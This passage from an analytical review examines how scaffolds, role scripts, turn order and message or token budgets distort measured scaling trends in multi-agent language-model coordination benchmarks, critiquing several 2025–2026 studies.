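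In real data too, the trend can depend on how results are measured. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models, each with seven scaffolds, on 274 tasks. When a score of 0.8 counted as success, stronger models depended less on the scaffold (rank correlation −0.73). When only full credit counted, the relationship disappeared or reversed slightly (+0.16). *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five scaffolds on models from 0.75B to 4.7B parameters. Earlier work had made conflicting predictions about whether stronger or weaker models gain more from a scaffold, and these data could support either prediction, depending on how gain was measured.

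### How a scaffold can flatten or reverse a trend

A scaffold that helps weak models most will make a trend flatter. Suppose the agents in the five-handoff task follow the script and get up to five attempts at each handoff, with the same chance of success each time. The small model then completes 85% of tasks and the large one nearly 100%. Most of the difference between them disappears because the large model has little room left to improve. But if the small model just repeats its failed command, it stays at 3% while the large model still improves, so the trend becomes steeper than it was without retries.

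In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini had an average accuracy of 0.488 on four benchmarks, including tests of reasoning about what other people believe. With the best scaffold, it outscored the larger GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B, which had no scaffolds, on every benchmark. A leaderboard that mixed these scaffolded and unscaffolded results would show accuracy falling as model size increased.

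*Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, found that the gains from complex scaffolds generally declined as models became more capable, but the decline was less steady for DeepSeek models than for Qwen models. This may be because the weakest models can't use a complex scaffold, while the strongest barely need one. In that case, a scaffold would steepen the scaling trend among weak models and flatten it among strong ones.

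Scaffolds can also limit stronger models. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 both scored 0.574 for quality in teams with fixed roles, but 0.594 and 0.519 respectively when the agents organised themselves. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) found that a prompt's effect reversed between models on school mathematics problems. Compared with a simple request to think step by step, a prompt with strict rules, including a ban on common sense, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 93% to 97%. The same rules lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 96.4% to 94.0%, partly because it followed them too literally.

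Khan's result is weak evidence. The GPT-4o figures come from 100 problems, so the improvement is four more correct answers. The paper also lists a GPT-5 version dated October 2024, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so it is unclear which model Khan tested.

Scaffolds don't always matter this much. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares three scaffolds for coding agents on seven models. On the larger set of tasks, two scaffolds on the same model scored within five percentage points of each other in eight of twelve comparisons. No scaffold was consistently best, and one apparent difference appeared only in a second run. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds. Reliability was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, with wide uncertainty around both figures. Both papers tested single agents, so their results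 don't show how sensitive a coordination test would be to the choice of scaffold.

### The metric argument about emergent abilities

An older dispute over the "emergent" abilities of larger language models raised a similar problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the reported jumps in performance came from the choice of metric.

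Suppose a model with *N* parameters gets each token right with probability *p*(*N*), and an answer counts as correct only if all *L* of its tokens are right. If errors are independent, then:

$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^L, \qquad p(N) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Here *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative, so *p* rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. But accuracy on long answers stays near zero for small models and then climbs steeply. The five-handoff calculation has the same form, with handoffs in place of tokens.

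Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models that added four-digit numbers and multiplied two-digit ones. As models grew, performance seemed to jump when an answer had to be entirely correct, but improved gradually when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test problems, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labelled as emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under one of two metrics. One required the exact answer, and the other gave credit only if the model assigned the highest probability to the correct option.

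Later work suggests that the metric explains some jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests of models on multiple-choice exam questions at different stages of training. Performance began to improve only once the models' training loss (a measure of how badly they predict text) fell below a certain level. This was also true with two continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the case for continuous measures but still reports abrupt changes. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also concludes that some discontinuities persist.

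All-or-nothing metrics are still legitimate despite this argument, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out. A customer who orders soup needs a complete soup, and a success rate measures that better than partial credit does.

The argument applies well to how coordination tests are scored. In *Collab-Overcooked*, for example, larger Qwen models make more progress on recipes that none of them reliably completes. Giving partial credit and running more trials are sensible ways to address that kind of floor effect.

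Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis carries over less well to the rest of the scaffold. They could change the metric and rescore the same answers, but changing a role script changes what the agents do, so the evaluator has to run the test again. The evaluator also can't tell from a smoother metric which ability is behind a trend. In the five-handoff example, the number of successful handoffs rises gradually with model size, but the improvement is still entirely in formatting.

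The assumption that errors are independent is also more doubtful for handoffs than for tokens, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that it is false even for tokens. If the first ingredient never reaches the chef, every later step fails, while a pair that agrees on a good method early may succeed at all the remaining handoffs. The fifth root in the example would then misestimate how well agents choose, even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

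## What changes when the evaluator fixes the roles and the order of turns?

Role scripts and turn order can each remove part of the coordination problem. A script assigns each agent its tasks, and taking turns can let an agent see what its partner did instead of having to predict it. Scaffolds often supply both, as the one in *Collab-Overcooked* does. A good score then doesn't show which one helped, or whether the agents could have coordinated without either.

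### Four agents and four jobs

Suppose four agents have to cover four jobs, and the team succeeds only if every job gets done. If each agent picks a job at random without knowing what the others have picked, there are 256 equally likely combinations. In 24 of them every agent has a different job, so the chance of success is:

$$P(\text{all jobs covered}) = \frac{4!}{4^4} = \frac{24}{256} \approx 9.4\%$$

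If the agents choose one after another and can see the earlier choices, they can succeed every time, because each agent avoids the jobs already taken and the last agent takes the only one left. They do this without getting any better at anticipating each other. The improvement comes from seeing the earlier choices, since agents who choose in turn without seeing them still succeed only 9.4% of the time.

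A round of announcements helps less. Suppose each agent announces a random job and keeps it if no other agent announced the same one. The rest then choose again, simultaneously and at random, among the remaining jobs. The team succeeds about 43% of the time.

Fixed roles guarantee success if every agent can do the job it receives, and a good assignment makes the task easier. But fixed roles also prevent an agent from taking the job it does best or stepping in when a partner gets stuck, so a poor assignment can hold back a team of very capable agents.

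Copies of one model with the same prompt might do worse than agents choosing at random, because they might all pick the first job on the list and never cover all four. If the prompt gives each agent a number, each might take the job with its own number, and they would succeed without communicating. Agents without a script need something like these numbers to break ties.

Models can still perform differently when agents act in turn. If larger models read the record of earlier choices more reliably, their advantage multiplies with each turn, as in the five-handoff example. When each of the last three agents picks a free job with probability *r*, the team succeeds with probability *r*³, which is 22% when *r* is 0.6 and 86% when *r* is 0.95.

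### Choosing roles in turn, all at once or on instruction

Dochkina compared several ways of dividing work in teams of language-model agents. The tasks were written assignments, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system or resolving a conflict over resources between the chief executive, the legal department and the finance chief. In a pilot, teams of eight GPT-4.1-mini agents tried four protocols.

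| Protocol | How agents get their roles | What an agent sees before it contributes | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns a role to each of the others, who then work in parallel | The coordinator's instructions | 0.640 |
| Sequential | In a fixed order, each agent chooses its own role or sits out | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce a role, then all make a final choice | The roles that the others announced | 0.510 |
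| Shared | All agents choose at the same time | A record of roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

A separate model rated each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use. The score is the sum of the four ratings divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1. Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared, a difference of about 3.5 points out of 16.

The low score for Shared fits the four-jobs example, because agents that pick roles at the same time often choose the same one. Broadcast did hardly any better, although a round of announcements should prevent some clashes. Dochkina points out that agents may change their intentions between the two rounds. Two agents that announce the same role might also both switch to the same alternative.

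Sequential's advantage over Coordinator is harder to explain, because a coordinator can also prevent duplication. Dochkina argues that finished work is more informative than one agent's plan, which may be poor. But agents in the Sequential protocol could also correct and extend earlier agents' work, while agents under a coordinator worked in parallel. The answer might have improved with each pass even if the roles had been fixed. Testing teams that work in sequence with assigned roles would separate the two effects, but none of the four protocols has this design.

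Unlike a role script written by the evaluator, the Coordinator protocol has a language model write the assignments, so a more capable model may write better ones.

Sequential kept its lead in a larger test with teams of 16, on tasks with several dependent phases. It scored 0.875 against Coordinator's 0.767 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (14.1% higher), 0.829 against 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2 (12.4% higher), and 0.800 against 0.713 with GLM-5 (12.2% higher). The three models ranked in the same order under both protocols.

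### Do free roles help only the stronger models?

Dochkina compared free and fixed roles in teams of eight agents. Free roles raised Sonnet's score by 3.5% and lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. The paper concludes that agents benefit from choosing their own roles only above a certain level of capability.

If this is right, fixed roles can hide a real difference between models. But the score changes are small. Sonnet gained about a third of a point out of 16, and GLM-5 lost about nine tenths. The paper reports no confidence intervals or significance tests for this comparison, and two models are not enough to locate a threshold.

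GLM-5's other results also cast doubt on the idea that it is bad at choosing roles. It did better under Sequential, where it chose its own roles, than under Coordinator, which assigned them. This comparison is inconclusive because the team sizes differed and the tasks may have too. Something else in the free-role test may have hurt GLM-5's performance, such as how much of its partners' work it could see before choosing. If so, whether free roles help a model may depend on the order of turns.

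Dochkina attributes the threshold partly to self-assessment, because Sonnet's agents chose to sit out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5's only 0.8%. But Dochkina also writes that models below the threshold sit out too often, which doesn't describe GLM-5.

Sonnet's score differed much more between two other setups, at 0.689 in teams of 32 with fixed roles and 0.875 in teams of 16 under Sequential. Dochkina acknowledges that the conditions were different but still sees the result as consistent with the idea that strong reasoning models benefit most from freedom. The team size, the tasks and the way agents were connected all changed along with the roles. The tasks alone could easily account for the whole difference, since GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 0.986 on the easiest level of task to 0.614 on the hardest.

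DeepSeek v3.2 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.978 with fixed roles and 0.829 under Sequential. If the two setups were comparable, fixed roles would lower Sonnet's score and raise DeepSeek's, although the paper counts both as strong models.

The paper claims that the protocol explains 44% of the variation in quality and the choice of model about 14%, but the 44% is the gap between the best and worst protocols for one model, not a share of the variance. In the test with teams of 32 and fixed roles, the gap between the best and worst of four models was 174%. Whether the protocol or the model seems more important depends on which protocols and models the evaluator includes.

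All of these scores come from language-model judges, with no human ratings to check them against. Such judges may prefer longer answers, as Dochkina notes, and the protocols may well produce answers of different lengths. The judge also changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 between series of experiments, so scores from different series aren't comparable, although both of Sonnet's scores come from the series judged by GPT-5.4. The tasks were synthetic, and rate limits prevented some models from completing all of them. The paper has a single author, who promised to release the code and data only on acceptance, so an independent replication would be valuable. The most credible finding is the advantage of Sequential over Coordinator, because it appeared in three models with 120 tasks each.

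### When agents divide up programming work

Programming teams did badly in one test when the agents chose their own roles. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five agents a set of 20 subtasks, such as the functions of a mathematics library. The researchers either assigned the subtasks in advance or let the agents claim subtasks themselves and message each other as they worked. All the agents in a team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

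The researchers measured speedup, the time one agent takes divided by the time the team takes. Amdahl's law, a result from computer science, gives an upper limit. If a fraction *p* of the work can proceed in parallel, then *N* agents can achieve at most:

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

Five agents can thus be up to 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work can proceed in parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast when 20% can. The formula ignores the time agents spend coordinating, so a team that has to decide who does what will fall further below the limit.

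| Median result | Work assigned in advance | Agents claim work themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed software tests | 4 | 19 |
| Delay from the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speedup of 0.88 means a team took longer than a single agent. Agents that claimed their own work sometimes edited the same file at the same time, rewrote a file that a partner had finished, or started a subtask before the ones it depended on were ready. They also sent more messages and had more rounds in which they finished nothing. But free roles shortened the delays caused by slow agents, because the others could take over unfinished work.

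The programming agents worked at the same time, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Dochkina's. In Dochkina's pilot, too, free roles did badly when agents chose simultaneously and well when each agent could see finished work first. Together, the two studies suggest that the value of free roles depends on turn order, as in the four-jobs example. It also depends on how much damage a clash does. Two agents who discuss the same risk in a business plan waste some effort, while two who edit the same file can destroy each other's work.

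Mieczkowski and colleagues had also written the dependencies between subtasks, so they were well placed to divide the work. An evaluator who had to guess the dependencies might assign the work badly.

This study scales the number of agents, not model size. In the self-organised teams, token use rose with the number of agents, but speedup did not. Assigning the work made teams faster and led to fewer failed tests with each of the three models, which suggests that the benefit isn't specific to one model. These results don't show whether a more capable model would benefit more or less.

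### Moving at the same time or in turn

The Dining Philosophers problem, a classic in computer science, isolates the effect of turn order better. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, they reach a deadlock, in which every philosopher holds one fork and waits for another.

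Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave this problem to groups of five agents that all used the same model and could not exchange messages. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in deadlock. They also counted a run as a deadlock if time ran out before every philosopher had eaten enough.

| Model | Simultaneous moves | Moves in turn | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25 | 0 | 20 |
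| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 60 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70 | 25 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77 | 0 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| Random legal moves | 13 | 0 | 30 |

When the agents moved simultaneously, all five models deadlocked more often than a program that moved at random, although for GPT-5.2 the difference could be chance. Random moves help because they rarely coincide, whereas copies of one model tend to reason alike and reach for the fork on the same side. When the agents moved in turn, each could see which forks its neighbours had taken, and the problem disappeared for three of the five models.

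Fixing the order of turns removed the original difficulty, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed some runs because its agents waited too often and ran out of time. Waiting made up about 36% of their actions in those runs, compared with 11% for Gemini's agents in successful ones.

The choice of measure matters too. GPT-5.2's group ate 0.446 meals per timestep with simultaneous moves and 0.115 when moving in turn, so an evaluator who counted meals would conclude that turn-taking lowered performance. By the same measure, Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well as GPT-5.2 when moves were simultaneous, at 0.455 meals per timestep.

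A role script can solve the same problem without turn-taking. In one variant, even-numbered philosophers were prompted to pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Gemini's deadlock rate with simultaneous moves fell from 90% to 0% (20 runs).

In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiments, deadlock rates ranged from 0% to 60% depending on the model, even when agents moved in turn under the same rules. They also tested the different prompts only on Gemini. Their conclusion that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate is therefore too strong.

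### Who speaks first and who speaks last

The order of turns can matter even when all agents have the same instructions. The maze test transcripts suggest why o3 and gpt-4.1-mini did better together when o3 wrote the first message. o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, stating the starting position, asking for the missing cells and proposing what to do next. When gpt-4.1-mini opened, it explained what the map's symbols meant but not how to refer to a cell. o3 then partly copied its style and planned a few steps at a time instead of trying to establish the whole map.

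Davidson and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping models mid-dialogue. In one version, o3 started with a weaker partner, and a copy of the weaker model then took o3's place. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the result. o3 could see only half the maze when it wrote that message, so it couldn't have given away the route. In the reverse version, two weak models started and o3 later replaced one of them. The replacement helped less the longer the weak models had already talked.

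The opening message partly serves as a role script, because it sets conventions that the partner only has to follow. An evaluator who chooses which model opens therefore also chooses which model sets those conventions.

In some multi-agent debates, the last position matters most. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a model answer a question independently, read each other's answers and revise their own. The copies revised at the same time, so "position" means where an agent's answer appears in the other agents' prompts. Debate is a limited test of coordination, since the agents need to reach the right answer but don't have to fit their actions together.

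Accuracy was about the same whether the order was fixed or random, although agents agreed with each other more when it was fixed. But accuracy rose substantially when the researchers put the correct answers last. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of reasoning problems. The number before each arrow is for the usual order, and the number after it is for the order with correct answers last. The two DeepSeek models are smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

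| Model | Logical Deduction | Geometric Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.2 → 64.0 | 25.2 → 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 → 81.8 | 64.8 → 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.0 → 89.6 | 65.2 → 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.6 → 99.6 | 79.6 → 81.6 |

On Logical Deduction, the gap between the two Qwen models shrank from 29.2 to 17.8 points. On Geometric Shapes, the smaller DeepSeek model went from 14.4 points behind the larger one to 8 points ahead. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, model size hardly affected the gain, which was 6.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.0 for Qwen2.5-7B.

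Smaller models may be more easily swayed by whatever they read last. In a separate experiment on three questions, Zhang and colleagues found that later answers had more influence than earlier ones, whether or not they were correct. Another possible reason for the pattern is that order can only matter when agents disagree, and copies of a very accurate model rarely do. The 14B DeepSeek model also had almost no room to improve on Logical Deduction.

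An evaluator normally can't put correct answers last, because that requires knowing them, and doing so also gives the agents a hint. An evaluator can instead put the most widely shared answer last, which raised accuracy on Logical Deduction by 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. On Geometric Shapes, the gains were 3.2 and 3.6 points. These gains were smaller than those from putting correct answers last, and the smaller model did not consistently gain more.

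### When agents don't keep to their roles

A role script divides a problem only if the agents keep to their parts. In *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir examined this with a logic puzzle about the residents, colours, pets and drinks of four houses. One agent had clues about which things go together, another about positions, and a third about what could not be true. A language-model planner repeatedly chose which agent to consult and what to ask about.

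The agents were either language models or programs written in Prolog, a logic programming language. The Prolog programs could draw only the conclusions that their own clues supported. Some language models received their clues in ordinary language and others in a style resembling Prolog.

| Agents | Outcome | Actions within the role | Unsupported eliminations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, ordinary prompts | Solved | 88.9% | 4 |
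| Language models, Prolog-style prompts | Solved | 81.0% | 12 |
| Prolog programs | Stalled | 100% | 0 |

An agent makes an unsupported elimination when it rules out a possibility that its own clues leave open. For example, the agent with the clues about positions might rule out a pet for a house when none of its clues exclude that pet. The teams that solved the puzzle made unsupported eliminations, and the team that kept strictly to its roles got stuck. Osama and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent success in coordination came from agents reasoning beyond their roles.

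Agents didn't have to break their roles to solve the puzzle. When the researchers added checks on the planner's steps, the system with Prolog programs also found the correct solution. The original planner had kept asking similar questions without making progress, and the language models' extra eliminations may have made up for this. The measure of role-keeping also counts it as a violation when an agent rules out a possibility that is no longer on the list, so some violations may have been harmless repetition.

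The evidence comes from single runs on one small puzzle with an unnamed language model, so it doesn't show whether violations increase with capability. If larger models were better at guessing what their partners know, they could rely less on their partners and still score higher in a test with fixed roles, and the higher joint score would look like better coordination.

### Which effects depend on the model?

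If a change of scaffold adds about the same amount to every model's score, it raises the scaling trend without changing its slope. Dochkina found roughly this when comparing Sequential with Coordinator. The gain was slightly larger for Sonnet, but the three models would have ranked in the same order under either protocol. The advantage of assigning programming work in advance is also best treated as an average effect. Dochkina's pilot used only one model, so it could not have revealed an interaction between scaffold and model.

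In the Dining Philosophers results, the effect of turn order depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 27 of 30 runs with simultaneous moves and in none of 30 when moving in turn, while Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 11 of 20 and 12 of 20, respectively. Claude did better than Gemini with simultaneous moves but worse when moving in turn, and both differences are unlikely to be chance. The effect doesn't necessarily depend on capability, because the five models come from different companies and their results don't form a series by size.

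The maze test links the order of turns to capability more directly. A pair made up of o3 and gpt-4.1-mini scores 0.77 when o3 opens and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini opens. With gpt-4.1-mini as the partner, an evaluator who always let the tested model open would therefore measure a larger gain from gpt-4.1-mini to o3 than one who always let the partner open. The debate results depend on model size within two model families, but the largest effects required the researchers to know the answers.

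There is much less evidence that fixed roles alone change a scaling trend. The main evidence is Dochkina's comparison of Sonnet and GLM-5, where the effect of free roles differed by 0.075 between them. The breakdown in *Collab-Overcooked* without collaboration instructions may be a larger effect of the same kind, but those instructions covered much more than who had which role.

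## What do limits on messages, tokens and steps change?

Evaluators have to limit the length of a test, because two agents can keep talking indefinitely and every message costs money. Agents that are slow to agree do worse under a tight limit but can catch up under a loose one. The same models can therefore show a steep scaling trend under one limit and none under another.

### Six kinds of limit

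"Budget" can refer to several things that run out at different times.

| Limit | What it counts | What can happen when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Each message that an agent sends | The agents must act on what they have agreed so far, or the run ends |
| Rounds | Each cycle in which every agent may speak or act | Agents that haven't answered yet lose their chance |
| Tokens per message | The length of one message | The message breaks off, and a command without its closing bracket may be unreadable |
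| Total tokens | All the text that agents write, and sometimes all that they read | The run ends early, even if the agents sent few messages |
| Context | The text that a model can take in at once | The scaffold drops older text, such as an early agreement about who does what |
| Environment steps | Moves in the game or other environment | The task ends unfinished, however good the plan was |

Scores also depend on how the evaluator treats a run that reaches its limit. A pair that runs out of turns in the maze test keeps partial credit for the distance it covered, while other tests count a missing answer as wrong. Some limits take effect without ending the run. If the scaffold deletes old messages to save space, an agent may break an agreement it can no longer see, and the transcript will look like poor coordination.

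Limits on action can affect comparisons as much as limits on talk, and the time limit in *Collab-Overcooked* is an example. Agents may also behave differently if they are told the limit. An agent told that it has ten messages can put several proposals in a single message.

### A cap of ten messages or twenty

Suppose a small model needs 14 messages to agree on a plan with its partner, and a large model needs 8. With a cap of 10, the small model always fails and the large one always passes, so the evaluator sees a strong scaling trend. With a cap of 20, both pass and the trend disappears. It also disappears with a cap of 5, because both fail.

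Real pairs don't need the same number of messages every time. Suppose the small model needs anywhere from 10 to 18 messages and the large one from 4 to 12, with every number equally likely. The averages are still 14 and 8.

| Message cap | Small model succeeds | Large model succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 33% | 33 points |
| 10 | 11% | 78% | 67 points |
| 14 | 56% | 100% | 44 points |
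| 18 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The large model is more efficient, which matters to anyone who pays for messages. But a cap of 10 messages makes a difference in efficiency look like a difference in ability. The evaluator could avoid this by also reporting how many messages each pair needed under a loose cap.

The trend can also go the other way. If the larger model asks more questions before choosing a plan, a tight cap may stop it before it can use the answers.

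### How a fixed budget shrinks as teams grow

A team of *N* agents contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. Two agents form one pair, ten form 45, and a hundred form 4,950. If the whole team is limited to 90 messages, two agents can exchange all 90, but ten agents have an average of only two per pair. In a team of a hundred, most pairs can't exchange any messages directly.

If each agent can send a fixed number of messages, the team's total grows with its size, but more slowly than the number of pairs. With nine messages each, agents in a team of ten can contact every partner once, while agents in a team of a hundred can contact only one partner in eleven. Teams can avoid this problem by sending everything through a coordinator, which needs only *N* − 1 connections. A fixed cap therefore makes large teams depend more on their communication structure, and a fall in score as the team grows may show only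 that the cap was too low for that structure.

### Teams that fail with budget to spare

Large teams can also fail when they have plenty of budget left. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided data equally among teams of 2 to 100 agents and asked every agent for an answer that depended on all the data. The 30 tasks fall into three groups. In the first, agents only have to combine their local results, as in finding the largest number. In the second, they mainly need results from their neighbours, as in calculating a running total. In the third, any agent may need data from any other, as in sorting.

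All agents in a team used the same model, and the prompts assigned no roles. The agents communicated by direct message, by broadcast to the whole team or through shared files. They had up to 100 rounds, and a missing answer counted as wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three models, averaged over the three channels.

| Tasks | 2 agents | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
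|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine local results | 85.0 | 72.0 | 68.7 | 65.7 | 38.1 | 40.6 |
| Use neighbours' results | 61.7 | 55.3 | 28.3 | 29.5 | 17.4 | 14.3 |
| Use data from anyone | 36.2 | 17.2 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The round limit doesn't seem to explain the decline. Successful runs took 8.3 rounds on average and failed ones 12.7, far below the limit of 100. DeepSeek's agents also had context to spare, using 7.5% of it on average and never more than 77%.

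Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs. In 37% of them, an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough partners. One agent in a team of 100 did so after receiving data from only 28. In 30% of runs the agents submitted different answers, and in 29% an agent had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

The researchers conclude that agents communicate well but can't combine the information they gather. The miscalculations support this, but the most common failure was stopping too early, which means many agents hadn't gathered enough of it.

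Some failures also have little to do with coordination. To find the winner of a vote or calculate an XOR checksum, which combines numbers bit by bit, agents only need to pool their local results. DeepSeek's teams scored 100% on the vote but 6.1% on the checksum, probably because of the arithmetic.

The amount of data also grew with the team, so 100 agents had 50 times as much to process as two. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues gave the same data to a single agent and calculated the share of its success that a team lost:

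$$\text{Relative coordination cost} = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{team}}}{S_{\text{single}}}$$

On the tasks that may need data from anyone, teams of GPT-OSS-120B lost 49% with two agents and 100% with 50 or more. The 100% loss is from a low baseline, since a single agent with the data for 100 agents succeeded only 10% of the time. The team scores in this comparison are also well above the same model's scores in the main results, with pairs averaging 62% here and 34% there. The exact losses are therefore uncertain, although the general decline appears in all three models.

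The choice of channel affected the models differently. These are percentages of correct answers over all tasks and team sizes.

| Model | Direct messages | Broadcast | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9 | 40.4 | 31.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 10.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

DeepSeek led GPT-OSS by 26 points with broadcasts and by 15.5 with shared files. The channel alone can therefore change the gap between models, though this isn't evidence about model size, because the models come from different companies. A cap on messages would make the choice of channel matter even more, because an agent needs 99 direct messages to tell 99 partners something but only one broadcast.

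### Does a team beat one agent on the same budget?

A team often uses more computation than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to account for the budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) set out to do this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a 260-configuration study that later appeared as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and the scaffold combines their results at the end. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the other agents can also talk to each other. The changes below are relative to the single agent's average score, so a rise from 0.349 to 0.631 is an 80.8% increase.

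| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.349 | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
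| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.522 | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 0.568 | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to whether agents can divide the work. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. In PlanCraft, each action changes the inventory on which the next action depends, so agents can do little in parallel.

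### Were the budgets really equal?

The paper's descriptions of the budgets conflict. One passage says that single agents and teams had the same maximum number of iterations in total, and another says that they had the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. But the listed settings allow up to 10 iterations for a single agent, 27 for a decentralised team (three agents, three rounds and three iterations per round), and 45 for the agents under a centralised team's orchestrator.

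The results don't fit equal token use either. A single agent and a hybrid team had almost the same average success rate, at 46.6% and 45.2%, but the single agent had five times as much success per token. With equal token use, their success per token would have been about the same.

How to interpret the gains and losses depends on whether teams and single agents had the same total token budget. If teams had more computation, their losses on PlanCraft are more striking, but some of their gain on Finance Agent may have come from the extra computation. If the budgets were equal, the gain on Finance Agent is better evidence for teamwork, and the losses on PlanCraft may partly reflect how few tokens each agent had. Kim and colleagues explain the PlanCraft losses this way, but their explanation requires that the total budget was fixed.

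They also estimated how conversations grow with the number of agents *n*:

$$\text{Turns} = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with the 7.2 a single agent took on average. A total budget of 4,800 tokens would then leave about 31 tokens per turn, roughly a sentence or two. This extrapolates from much smaller teams, but it shows how quickly a fixed budget could become too small as agents are added.

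### The saturation threshold

Kim and colleagues put the level above which more agents are unlikely to help at a single-agent score of about 45%. They derived this threshold from a regression, a formula fitted to the results of all the configurations. Leaving aside the other terms, the estimated effect of more agents is:

$$0.040 - 0.236\,B$$

*B* is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect falls to zero when *B* is 0.17, which the researchers convert to a score of about 45%. The first number in the formula is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second were exact, the threshold could lie between 0.31 standard deviations below the average and 0.66 above it.

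The statistical support is also weaker than it appears. The threshold depends on the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which is no longer significant after either of Kim and colleagues' corrections. Its *p*-value is 0.105 when they allow for results from the same benchmark being related, and 0.084 when they allow for testing many terms. They call saturation their most robust finding because the term for the single agent's score remains significant after both corrections, but that term shows only that tasks which are easy for one agent are also easier for teams.

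The published scores for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench support the rule more directly. At least one of the four teams beat the single agent in all nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%, but in only one of the nine where it scored 45% or more. Each score covers 20 tasks, so the best of four teams should often beat a single agent by luck. The nine gains below 45% are therefore weak evidence, and the near absence of gains at or above 45% is more convincing.

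A single agent that already scores 80% also has less room to improve, however well it works with others. The published abstract describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

### How well can the formula predict a score?

The first version of the study covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks. Its formula explained 51% of the variation in held-out scores (a cross-validated *R*² of 0.513). When the researchers added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, *R*² fell to 0.373, or 0.413 with a measure of capability based on the same benchmarks.

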